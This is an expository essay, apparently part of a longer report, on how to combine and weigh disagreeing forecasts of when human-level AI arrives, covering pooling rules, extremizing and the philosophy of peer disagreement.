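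The logarithmic pool gives low probabilities a lot of weight, which is justified only if the people giving them know something. It combines 0.1% and 50% into about 3%, so one overconfident forecaster can nearly cancel another's even odds, and a forecast of zero makes the result zero. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against this rule with the example of two experts who put a claim at 1% and 10%. The logarithmic pool gives 3.2% and the linear pool, which averages the probabilities, gives 5.5%. The essay argues for 5.5% if the reader would trust either expert alone but doesn't know which to trust. Its argument is strongest where a small chance of something drastic matters most, since the average of two estimates is always at least half the higher one.

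Quantile averaging suits forecasters who use much the same model and differ because of noise in their inputs. It's also the easiest rule to apply to published forecasts, which often consist of just three dates. For the Automated Coder forecasts that Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland published in August, it gives a 10% chance by February 2027, a median of December 2028 and a 90% chance by spring 2050. A linear pool would require their full probability distributions.

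The evidence on quantile averaging conflicts. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) proves that the two averages have the same mean and that the quantile average always has the lower variance. On growth and inflation forecasts from the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, quantile averaging did better than probability averaging, both where the averaged probabilities were too confident and where they were not confident enough. But Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, tested quantile averaging on 49 studies in which panels of experts estimated quantities that could be checked against true values. In 28 of them, a standard test would reject the statistical accuracy of the quantile averages at the 5% level.

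The type of forecaster may explain the difference. Economists forecasting next year's inflation see the outcome every year and can learn how wide their ranges should be. Many expert panels get no such practice. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) points out that if everyone's range is too narrow, quantile averaging produces a range that is also too narrow. The paper proposes a compromise between quantile averaging and the linear pool, and suggests using past data to choose the balance between them. People who date human-level AI have even less feedback than Cooke's panels and no past data for choosing that balance, so the linear pool's extra width is a useful precaution.

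Another option, proposed in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, is to take the median of the forecasters' probabilities for each date. For the end of 2028 this gives Ben's 12%, and it would stay at 12% if Cleo moved her mean to 2150. Limiting the influence of extreme forecasts in this way helps if they are careless but does harm if they are informed. Dropping Cleo from the linear pool would cut its standard deviation from 13.0 years to 5.2, so a reader who discards outliers is claiming to be much more certain about the date.

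### Forecasters' own uncertainty and the spread between them

The variance of a linear pool splits exactly into two parts:

pooled variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of their means

The variances for Ana, Ben and Cleo are 4, 25 and 225, which average 84.7. The forecasters' means lie 9.7, 2.7 and 12.3 years from the pooled mean, and the squares of those distances average 84.2. The two averages add up to 168.9, whose square root is the 13.0 years in the table. Half of the pool's variance comes from the forecasters' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement. Quantile averaging ignores the disagreement, so it would give a standard deviation of 7.3 years even if all three forecasters had the same mean.

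The balance between forecasters' own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other differs between fields. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, a 2026 study of inflation forecasts, finds that when inflation is at its target, the forecasters' own uncertainty makes up nine-tenths of the pooled variance. When inflation falls below the target, their forecasts diverge, but each forecaster remains as confident as before. Disagreement can therefore change without a change in individual uncertainty, and a survey that collects only one date from each person measures only disagreement, the smaller part of the variance.

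Point forecasts are easier to collect than probability forecasts, so economists have long been tempted to use disagreement among them as a substitute for uncertainty. Zarnowitz and Lambros tested this in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (1992, first published in 1987), using a quarterly survey of forecasts for inflation and for the year's growth in American national output, measured in current dollars. Respondents gave a best guess for each, along with probabilities for a range of possible values. The next table compares the spread of their best guesses with the average standard deviation of their individual probability forecasts from 1969 to 1981, in percentage points.

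| Time to the end of the forecast year | Output: spread of guesses | Output: own uncertainty | Inflation: spread of guesses | Inflation: own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1½ quarters | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 2½ quarters | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| 3½ quarters | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 4½ quarters | 1.14 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The spread among forecasts was smaller than the forecasters' own uncertainty in seven of the eight comparisons, all except output at the longest range. The spread also varied much more from year to year. Where the two were clearly linked, a one-point rise in the spread typically went with a rise of only 0.1 to 0.2 points in the forecasters' own uncertainty. Zarnowitz and Lambros suggested that people may stay closer to the crowd when they feel unsure, because they don't want to make a mistake that nobody else made, so agreement can result from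 doubt.

### Errors that everyone shares

The same survey shows why even the forecasters' own uncertainty may understate the possible error. At the longest range, their best guesses for inflation were too low by an average of 1.2 points, while they differed from one another by only 0.7 points. Almost nobody had foreseen the price rises of the 1970s, so the forecasters erred in the same direction.

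Suppose each forecaster's error is the sum of a part that everybody shares, with variance cσ², and an individual part, with variance (1 − c)σ², where c is again the correlation between two forecasters' errors. Disagreement reflects only the individual part. If a typical forecaster is wrong by 10 years and c is 0.8, the dates will scatter around their average with a standard deviation of about 4.5 years, but the average itself will typically be wrong by 8.9 years, however many people contribute to it.

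The economists Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng argued in 2010 that the uncertainty of a forecast equals the disagreement among forecasters plus the variance they expect from future shocks that will affect everyone. Disagreement is therefore a better estimate of uncertainty when conditions are stable and the forecast looks only a short way ahead, and neither is true of forecast dates for human-level AI.

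If METR's estimate for Anthropic is too high, the AI Futures Project's forecasts are probably all too early, and their agreement does not make that error less likely. Similarly, Cooke (2025) found in *Wisdom or Madness* that, across expert panels whose answers could be checked, how much the experts agreed did not predict how well the panel performed.

None of the three pooling rules adds an allowance for shared error. The linear pool includes disagreement and stated uncertainty, so it covers a shared error only if the forecasters have each allowed for it in their own ranges. Anyone who thinks they haven't can widen the pooled curve by hand. For instance, allowing for a shared error with a standard deviation of five years adds 25 to the pooled variance, which raises the standard deviation in the example from 13.0 to 13.9 years for the linear pool and from 7.3 to 8.9 years for quantile averaging.

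### When the average is too cautious

Averaging can also make a forecast underconfident. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. If forecasters are calibrated, 80% of the events they rate 80% likely will happen. When the average of their forecasts is 80%, the event happens more than 80% of the time.

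An average ignores how separate pieces of evidence add up. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two forecasters each find an independent clue that multiplies the odds by four, so each says 80%. Someone who had both clues would multiply the odds by 16 and say 94%, but the linear and logarithmic pools both give 80%. If the two forecasters had found the same clue, 80% would be right.

Moving a pooled probability closer to 0 or 1 to make up for this is called extremizing. A common method multiplies the average log odds by a number a:

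pooled odds = (geometric mean of the forecasters' odds)^a

Setting a = 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while a = 2 turns odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1, which is correct for two independent clues. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a one-parameter rule of this kind on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The rule beat several widely used alternatives.

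Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, add a second cause. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so careless errors near either end can only pull the average towards the middle. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that, in its model, moving the average slightly away from the middle is more likely to improve it than to worsen it whenever forecasters hold different information.

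Extremizing is risky for AI dates. Forecasters who share most of their evidence need little extremizing, and the right amount has to be estimated from the outcomes of similar past questions, which don't exist for human-level AI. They do exist for weather. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) pools forecasts of when a weather event will happen, then makes the linear pool more or less confident using a curve with two parameters, both estimated from earlier forecasts and outcomes.

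The usual formula also pushes probabilities away from 50%, which makes sense only if a person without evidence would start at 50%. Suppose the proper starting point for "AGI by 2030" is 10% and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 20%. Each forecaster's evidence more than doubles the odds, and together their evidence supports 36%. The formula with a = 2 instead lowers the estimate to 6%. Forecasters disagree about the starting point for AGI almost as much as about the date, so the formula could easily move the estimate in the wrong direction.

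Extremizing a whole curve narrows it around the median. In the linear pool for Ana, Ben and Cleo, a = 2 would cut the chance by the end of 2028 from 30% to 15% and also reduce the chance of a very late date. That would be right for calibrated forecasters with separate evidence. According to *Forecast combinations*, the linear pool's extra width helps when the individual forecasters are overconfident, but the pool may still be too narrow if they also agree closely.

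### Intervals that do not overlap

A reader can sometimes show that a group is overconfident without waiting for the outcome. Ana's 80% interval ends in mid-2030, and Cleo's begins a couple of months later. The intervals don't overlap, so at most one can contain the true date. If both were right to be 80% sure, the probabilities of two incompatible outcomes would add up to 160%.

If n forecasters give intervals that don't overlap, at most one interval can be right, so the group's success rate is at most 1/n. That is 50% for two forecasters and 33% for three, against the 80% they claimed, so as a group their intervals are too narrow. We can't tell from this which forecaster is at fault. Ana may be far too confident while Cleo is sensible, or the reverse, or both intervals may miss the true date.

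A single case of 80% intervals that don't overlap doesn't prove that any forecaster is badly calibrated in general. Calibrated forecasters miss with one 80% interval in five, and a miss sometimes leaves two intervals apart. But when n intervals are all separate, at least n − 1 of them miss, and calibrated forecasters average only 0.2n misses per question. Their intervals can therefore all be separate on at most 0.2n ÷ (n − 1) of questions, which is 40% for two forecasters and 30% for three. A group whose intervals are all separate more often than that must be overconfident.

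The argument also depends on the confidence level. Two 50% intervals that don't overlap are consistent, since their probabilities add up to 100%, but a third would bring the total to 150%, which is impossible.

Two of the growth-curve forecasts do not overlap. Von Foerster and colleagues' margin of error ended in 2032 and Johansen and Sornette's began in 2042, so at most one of them can be right about the date of the break in population growth.

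The August 2026 intervals for an Automated Coder overlap from June 2027 to April 2030, so they pass this test. That is only weak reassurance, because forecasters who share a model will usually produce overlapping intervals even if the model is wrong.

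## Whether other people's disagreement should change your own estimate

A pooling rule suits a reader who has no forecast of their own. Someone who has already worked out a date may find that other capable people have studied the question and reached different answers. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about how far that discovery should change a person's credence, the probability they give to a claim.

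### Aumann's theorem

Under ideal conditions the disagreement should vanish. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must give an event the same probability if two conditions hold:

- They have a common prior, which means that before seeing any evidence they gave every possibility the same probability.
- Their current probabilities are common knowledge. Each knows the other's figure, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

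Dana and Eli don't have to share their evidence to reach the same estimate. Suppose they start from the same prior and their estimates are common knowledge, with Dana giving AGI by 2030 a 60% chance. In every situation that their common knowledge leaves open, Dana's evidence would lead her to 60%, so the average probability over all those situations is also 60%. By the same reasoning, that average equals Eli's estimate, so the two estimates must match.

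Two people can know each other's figures and still disagree, as an example adapted from Aumann shows. There are four equally likely scenarios, A, B, C and D, and AGI arrives by 2030 only in A and D. The truth is A. Dana's evidence tells her that the truth is A or B, so she says 50%. Eli's evidence rules out only D, so he says one third. Each can work out the other's figure, but the figures are not common knowledge, because Eli cannot rule out C. If the truth were C, Dana could not tell it from D and would not know Eli's figure.

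If they tell each other their estimates, they end up agreeing. Eli announces one third, so Dana learns that D is false. If C were true, her estimate would now fall to zero. She repeats 50% instead, so Eli rules out C and moves to 50% as well.

Neither condition holds for AI dates. Forecasters start from different priors, some based on the history of economic growth and others on the recent pace of AI. Their current probabilities are not common knowledge either, because most publish only a median or a few points on a curve, often months old and for slightly different events. It is also impossible to tell from a probability alone how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people know nothing about a coin's bias. Someone who has seen a single toss land heads should give heads a probability of two thirds on the next toss, and so should someone who has seen three heads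 in four tosses. A person told only that probability can't tell which set of tosses it came from.

Aumann himself had doubts about common priors. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily", which might be evidence against Harsanyi's view. But they might also disagree because they suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

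People who share a prior and have common knowledge of each other's estimates can still disagree. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof. These include common knowledge of what the shared prior is, and common knowledge that each person revises it by the standard rules of probability. Weakening any of the four makes lasting disagreement possible. A long public dispute about AI dates therefore doesn't prove that somebody is irrational.

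### The equal-weight view

Real forecasters need advice for less than ideal conditions. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that people should give an epistemic peer's opinion the same weight as their own, where a peer is someone as likely as they are to be right if the two disagree.

Elga's main argument concerns two friends who judge a long series of horse races. At the start, each thinks the other is an equally good judge, and nobody tells them the results. Suppose one of them, Dana, is entitled to be 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times and would conclude that she is the better judge. But she has learned only that they disagreed, which is no evidence about who is better. Elga concludes that she should have been only 50% confident each time. This holds even if Dana judged the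 races better, because she can't learn that by comparing verdicts.

One objection comes from the philosopher David Christensen, who imagines two friends splitting the bill for a modest dinner. One calculates that each owes $28, and the other gets $280. The first friend clearly needn't treat the two answers as equally likely. Elga agrees, because her confidence should depend on how likely she would have thought she was to be right, before doing the sum, given the circumstances of the disagreement. One of those circumstances is that she finds the other answer absurd. If each friend finds the other's answer absurd, and past disputes of that kind have split evenly, each should again give their own answer a 50% chance of being right. Forecasters who find 2027 absurd and forecasters who find 2100 absurd are close to that position, except that they have no past disputes to count.

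Another objection is that a person with 99 peers would have to give their own careful thinking only a hundredth of the weight. Elga accepts this. If 99 equally good mathematicians independently get the same answer to a sum and the hundredth gets a different one, the hundredth should assume that the others are right. AI forecasts are less independent than the answers in this example, because many forecasters read the same reports, so their agreement should count for less.

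### Kelly's total-evidence view

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal-weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose Dana and Eli study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 20%. Dana says 20%, and Eli, who has misread the evidence, says 80%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, whatever the evidence supports.

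Kelly assumes that people should respond to all the evidence they have. After comparing notes, Dana and Eli have the original evidence plus two new facts, that she estimated 20% from it and he estimated 80%. These facts point in opposite directions and, because Dana and Eli are peers, are about equally strong. The combined evidence therefore still favors the same side as the original evidence, but less strongly, so both should end up between 20% and 50%.

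He also describes two people who both misread evidence that supports 30%. One estimates 70% and the other 90%, so under the equal-weight rule both move to 80%. If following that rule were enough to make a belief reasonable, their 80% would now be reasonable, even though they reached it by averaging two similarly mistaken estimates.

Kelly thinks people should take their peers' opinions into account. He imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof and correctly judges it to be sound, but whose colleagues, consulted separately, all say it is faulty. She should become less confident even though they are wrong, because their judgment is evidence that she may have made a mistake. As more peers give their opinions, those opinions make up a larger share of the total evidence, until the original evidence hardly matters. This happens much more slowly when the peers' errors are correlated.

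The obvious objection to Kelly is that Dana can't tell from the inside that she is the one who read the evidence correctly. Eli feels just as sure, so if a rule favours whoever reasoned better, each will think it favours their own estimate. Kelly answers that people have some ability to judge the quality of their reasoning, and that good and bad reasoning don't deserve equal trust just because they feel the same. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* calls Kelly's challenge ingenious but maintains that something close to equal weight must be right.

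How far a reader should move towards someone else's AI date depends on whether anyone can check the reasoning behind it. A reader in 2020 could see that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress rested on very little research, and a reader with better evidence about that rate had good reason to move less than halfway towards her date. Nobody could check the weight she gave to evolution in the same way, so a reader had no good reason to favour their own guess about it over hers.

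Kelly also argues that the equal weight view depends on the uniqueness thesis, the claim that any body of evidence supports exactly one rational credence. If 70% and 65% are both reasonable responses to the same evidence, and the two people who hold them know it, neither has an obvious reason to change their estimate. Kelly rejects the thesis, though his other arguments don't depend on rejecting it. Small differences over AI dates may well be reasonable. Cotra's conservative and aggressive settings put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 2% and 45%, and it's harder to believe that both are fully reasonable responses to the same evidence.

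### Who counts as a peer

Both views assume that the person who disagrees with you is a peer, but forecasters who use different methods may not have any peers. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as whether people have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too and doesn't count her as a peer. Elga argues that if Ann sets aside her opinions on all the related questions, she has too little left to form a definite opinion of Beth's judgement.

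Disputes about AI dates are similarly tied up with other disputes. Someone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and someone who expects them in the 2040s will usually also disagree about whether benchmarks predict useful work, whether a shortage of chips will slow research, and whether programmers can judge how much AI speeds up their own work, so each can point to a list of what they consider the other's mistakes.

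This makes it easy to count only like-minded people as peers. Elga discusses the complaint that his view means listening only to people one already agrees with. He replies that everyone should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind, and that people don't agree with their own political or scientific camp about everything. When two people differ only a little on related questions, his view requires them to bring their opinions much closer together than people usually do. But he thinks few disagreements about controversial issues are like this.

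Unlike Ann and Beth, forecasters can also judge each other on settled questions, such as those about test scores, chip prices and company revenue, without first agreeing about AGI. So far the results don't support dismissing either side. In the 2022 tournament, for example, specialists did better than superforecasters on AI but not overall.

A person can also be your peer on one input to a forecast and not on another. A chip analyst probably knows more than an economist about the future price of computing, and less about how quickly companies will adopt AI. It makes more sense to defer to each of them on the input they know better than to average their final dates.

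Philosophers usually require peers to have the same evidence, but this condition is hard to apply. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, give the example of two people who sort chicks by sex. Both look at the same bird but may unknowingly react to different features, so it is unclear whether they have the same evidence. Two forecasters looking at the same graph of AI progress could be in the same situation. Easwaran and colleagues therefore require only that a peer has formed an opinion responsibly, probably from different evidence.

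### Treating a credence as evidence

If the other person has different evidence, averaging your estimate with theirs can be a mistake. Christensen describes a doctor who is 97% confident about a drug dose and asks an equally qualified colleague, who independently concludes with 96% confidence that the same dose is right. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence, even though the colleague has just confirmed the answer.

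Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying instead. If one person's credence is p and the other's is q, both should move to:

pq ÷ (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

This is the same as multiplying their odds. It matches Bayes' rule if a peer's chance of reporting a probability q is proportional to q when the event will happen and to 1 − q when it won't.

| One credence | The other | Average | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
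| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.965 | 0.999 |

In the top row, 0.6 is mild evidence for the event and 0.2 is stronger evidence against it, so the result falls below the average. In the other rows, both people have evidence for the event, and more together than either has alone. The formula also gives the two people equal weight. Elga's argument supports giving peers equal weight, but it does not show that they should average their estimates.

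Another flaw of repeated averaging is that the result depends on the order of the conversations. Someone at 0.3 who averages first with a peer at 0.5 and then with one at 0.8 ends at 0.6. In the opposite order they end at 0.525, and averaging all three at once gives 0.533. Multiplication gives the same result in any order.

Like the usual formula for extremizing, this one assumes that a person without evidence would start at 50%. Easwaran and colleagues let the user choose another "break-even" point, a credence that counts as no evidence either way. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, another gives it 5%, and they have independent evidence. With a break-even point of 50%, the result is 2%, because both figures count as evidence against. If both would have said 10% before seeing their evidence, the break-even point is 10% and the result is 17%, close to the average of 17.5%.

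Multiplying odds fails badly when people share evidence. If ten forecasters start at 50%, read the same report and each move to 60%, multiplying their odds gives 98%, because it counts one report ten times. The right answer is 60%. When people have the same evidence and differ only because one of them may have misread it, averaging or Kelly's view works better than multiplying.

Deferring completely is right when the other person knows everything you know and more, and reasons at least as well. The formula gives this result if you use your own credence as the break-even point. METR's staff saw evidence at Anthropic that outsiders can't see, so if you trust their judgement, you have good reason to adopt their estimate of how much faster the company is improving its models. This argument doesn't extend to the 2027 date that other forecasters drew from that estimate.

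*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) notes that multiplying opinions about objective chances has the effect of adding the other person's evidence to one's own. It also shows that laypeople can sometimes use this rule to resolve disagreements between experts. That would help a reader who has seen only the experts' figures, but the reader would still need to know how much evidence the experts share.

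### What four months of argument changed

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also tested what happens when people who disagree talk at length. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports its results on AI. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting in several stages, partly in teams. The organisers gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

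Participants forecast the date of the first publicly known AI system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 32 to 34 | 23 to 24 | 9 |
| Median date | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
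| 90% interval | 2035 to 2120 | 2029 to 2097 | 2029 to 2100 |
| Change in spread during the tournament | 38% narrower | – | 35% wider |

The superforecasters' estimates moved closer together, while the AI experts' estimates moved apart. The same happened on the question of whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, where the superforecasters' spread shrank by 42% and the AI experts' spread tripled. Only five AI experts answered that question, so one person changing their mind could explain the result.

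The superforecasters' and experts' medians were still 14 years apart after four months. Hadshar adds that the two groups disagreed on most of the tournament's questions, and most strongly on those about AI.

Even the superforecasters' convergence doesn't show that they were getting closer to the truth. For questions that would take decades to resolve, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. That gives participants a reason to converge whether or not the arguments persuade them. So the tournament is weak evidence that argument can narrow differences between people who think alike, and it gives little reason to expect that argument alone will close the gap between groups. Both groups stopped forecasting on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel now give slightly earlier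 dates than the experts, although the people and definitions have changed.

### Sorting disagreements by cause

People disagree about AI dates for several reasons, and each calls for a different response.

Forecasts can differ enormously because they define the event differently. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance of the four-part AI system by 2060. In a survey just afterwards, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance by 2070 of AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that changes the world as much as such AI would. They gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Two people who quote different figures from this list are forecasting different events, so their figures don't show that they disagree. They should both forecast the same event before either changes their estimate.

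Some of the variation is inconsistency. In the same survey, the AI experts gave a median probability of 15% to growth above 15% by 2070 but only 5% to the same event by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. It is worth asking someone the question in two or three ways before treating their number as a challenge to your own.

People who have different data should share it. If one forecast predates an important result, the person who made that forecast should usually do most of the revising. The LEAP panel's May 2026 dates, for example, came before METR's findings at Anthropic.

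Running one forecaster's inputs through another's model makes it easier to find where they disagree. Hadshar reports that when Cotra's model uses some of the superforecasters' answers but keeps her estimates of the computation needed for training, the chance that a project can afford to train transformative AI by 2050 falls from about 46% to 20%, and the median moves to about 2080. The chance by 2070 is about 35%, far above the 3.8% that superforecasters gave when asked directly about transformative AI, which the survey defined as explosive growth. Different inputs therefore explain part of their disagreement with Cotra, but much of the rest must come from the model's structure or the definition. The useful next step is to find an assumption on which the two sides expect different results within a year or two, and wait for those results.

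Differences in priors are the hardest to settle. Some tournament teams stressed how impressive recent progress was, and others replied that this gave too much weight to the recent past and that predictions of advanced AI had a poor record. New evidence doesn't necessarily narrow such disagreements. Suppose one person gives AGI by 2030 a 1% chance and another gives it 9%, and both agree that a new result multiplies the odds by ten. They move to about 9% and 50%, so the gap grows from 8 percentage points to about 40, although both have responded correctly. They can still compare the historical cases behind their priors, but they can't determine which prior was right from any single measurement.

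Forecasts should be corrected for the forecaster's incentives, but it is hard to know by how much. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of an over-optimistic basketball fan whose 60% forecast of a win counts as no evidence. Suppose the head of an AI company would typically give a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 whatever the evidence. A listener at 20% should stay there on hearing 60%, rise to 40% on hearing 80%, and fall to 10% on hearing 40%. An interested party's forecast can therefore inform only someone who knows what that person would have said anyway.

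Accusations about motive rarely come with such an estimate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* lists several that critics make against AI forecasters: that they want to build hype or frighten people, that they choose distant dates nobody can check, and that they choose early dates because they hope to live forever. The last two motives would bias the dates in opposite directions, so general suspicion of forecasters is no reason to expect a later date rather than an earlier one.

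### Two mistaken inferences

The disagreement is only weak evidence that human-level AI is far away, though some people conclude that it must be. Experts would probably agree more if the event were a month off, but wide disagreement is common before near events too. Forecasters' median dates for AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem ranged from 2035 to 2054, and AI solved one in 2026.

How much disagreement should change an estimate depends on how much more likely that disagreement is when the event is distant than when it is near. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of human-level AI within ten years. Suppose they also think disagreement as wide as today's is 90% likely if AI is further away than that, and 70% likely if it isn't. Seeing the disagreement should lower their estimate only from 50% to 44%.

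Disagreement can also make an early date more likely. If every forecaster's curve is centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of five years, the chance of arrival before 2030 is about 0.1%. If half of them instead centre theirs on 2030 and half on 2060, with the same standard deviation, the average date is still 2045, but the average chance of arrival before 2030 is 25%.

Disagreement among forecasters doesn't justify ignoring them, because their forecasts could be wrong in either direction. Alexander calls one version of this mistake the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", in which people keep believing that everything will stay normal because a forecast might be wrong. Someone who makes no allowance for human-level AI is also relying on a forecast, usually a more confident one than any group has published. Even the AI researchers whose median for full automation of labor was 2116 gave it a 10%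 chance of being feasible by 2037.

Disagreement among forecasts is a good reason to trust each one less. Alexander suggests treating forecasts as small updates that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty. A forecast that comes with a defined event, its inputs and its track record deserves more weight than a bare year.

### A range instead of one number

A person who has heard all the arguments may still have no good reason to choose 5% over 1% or 9%. Some philosophers therefore represent a person's opinion by a set of probability functions, which gives a range of credences for a claim. A range of 1% to 9% shows that reasonable starting points give different answers, whereas an average of 5% could also describe broad agreement. Lederman points out that Aumann's theorem still applies to each probability function in the set, so two people who start with the same set, and whose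 ranges are common knowledge, must end up with the same range.

Ranges also have problems. New evidence changes every value in a range and can make the range wider, as with the two people who started at 1% and 9%. A range that includes both 0 and 100% will never narrow, because no ordinary evidence can move a credence of exactly 0 or 100%. Someone who includes every opinion to be fair may therefore be unable to learn from new evidence.

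A range may also fail to settle a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million if AGI arrives by 2030. Judged by expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 5%. A range of 1% to 9% includes values on both sides of that threshold, so the buyer has to pick a number within it or adopt another rule, such as guarding against the worst case. If the range is 10% to 40%, the precaution is worth buying at every value, and the buyer doesn't need to resolve the disagreement.
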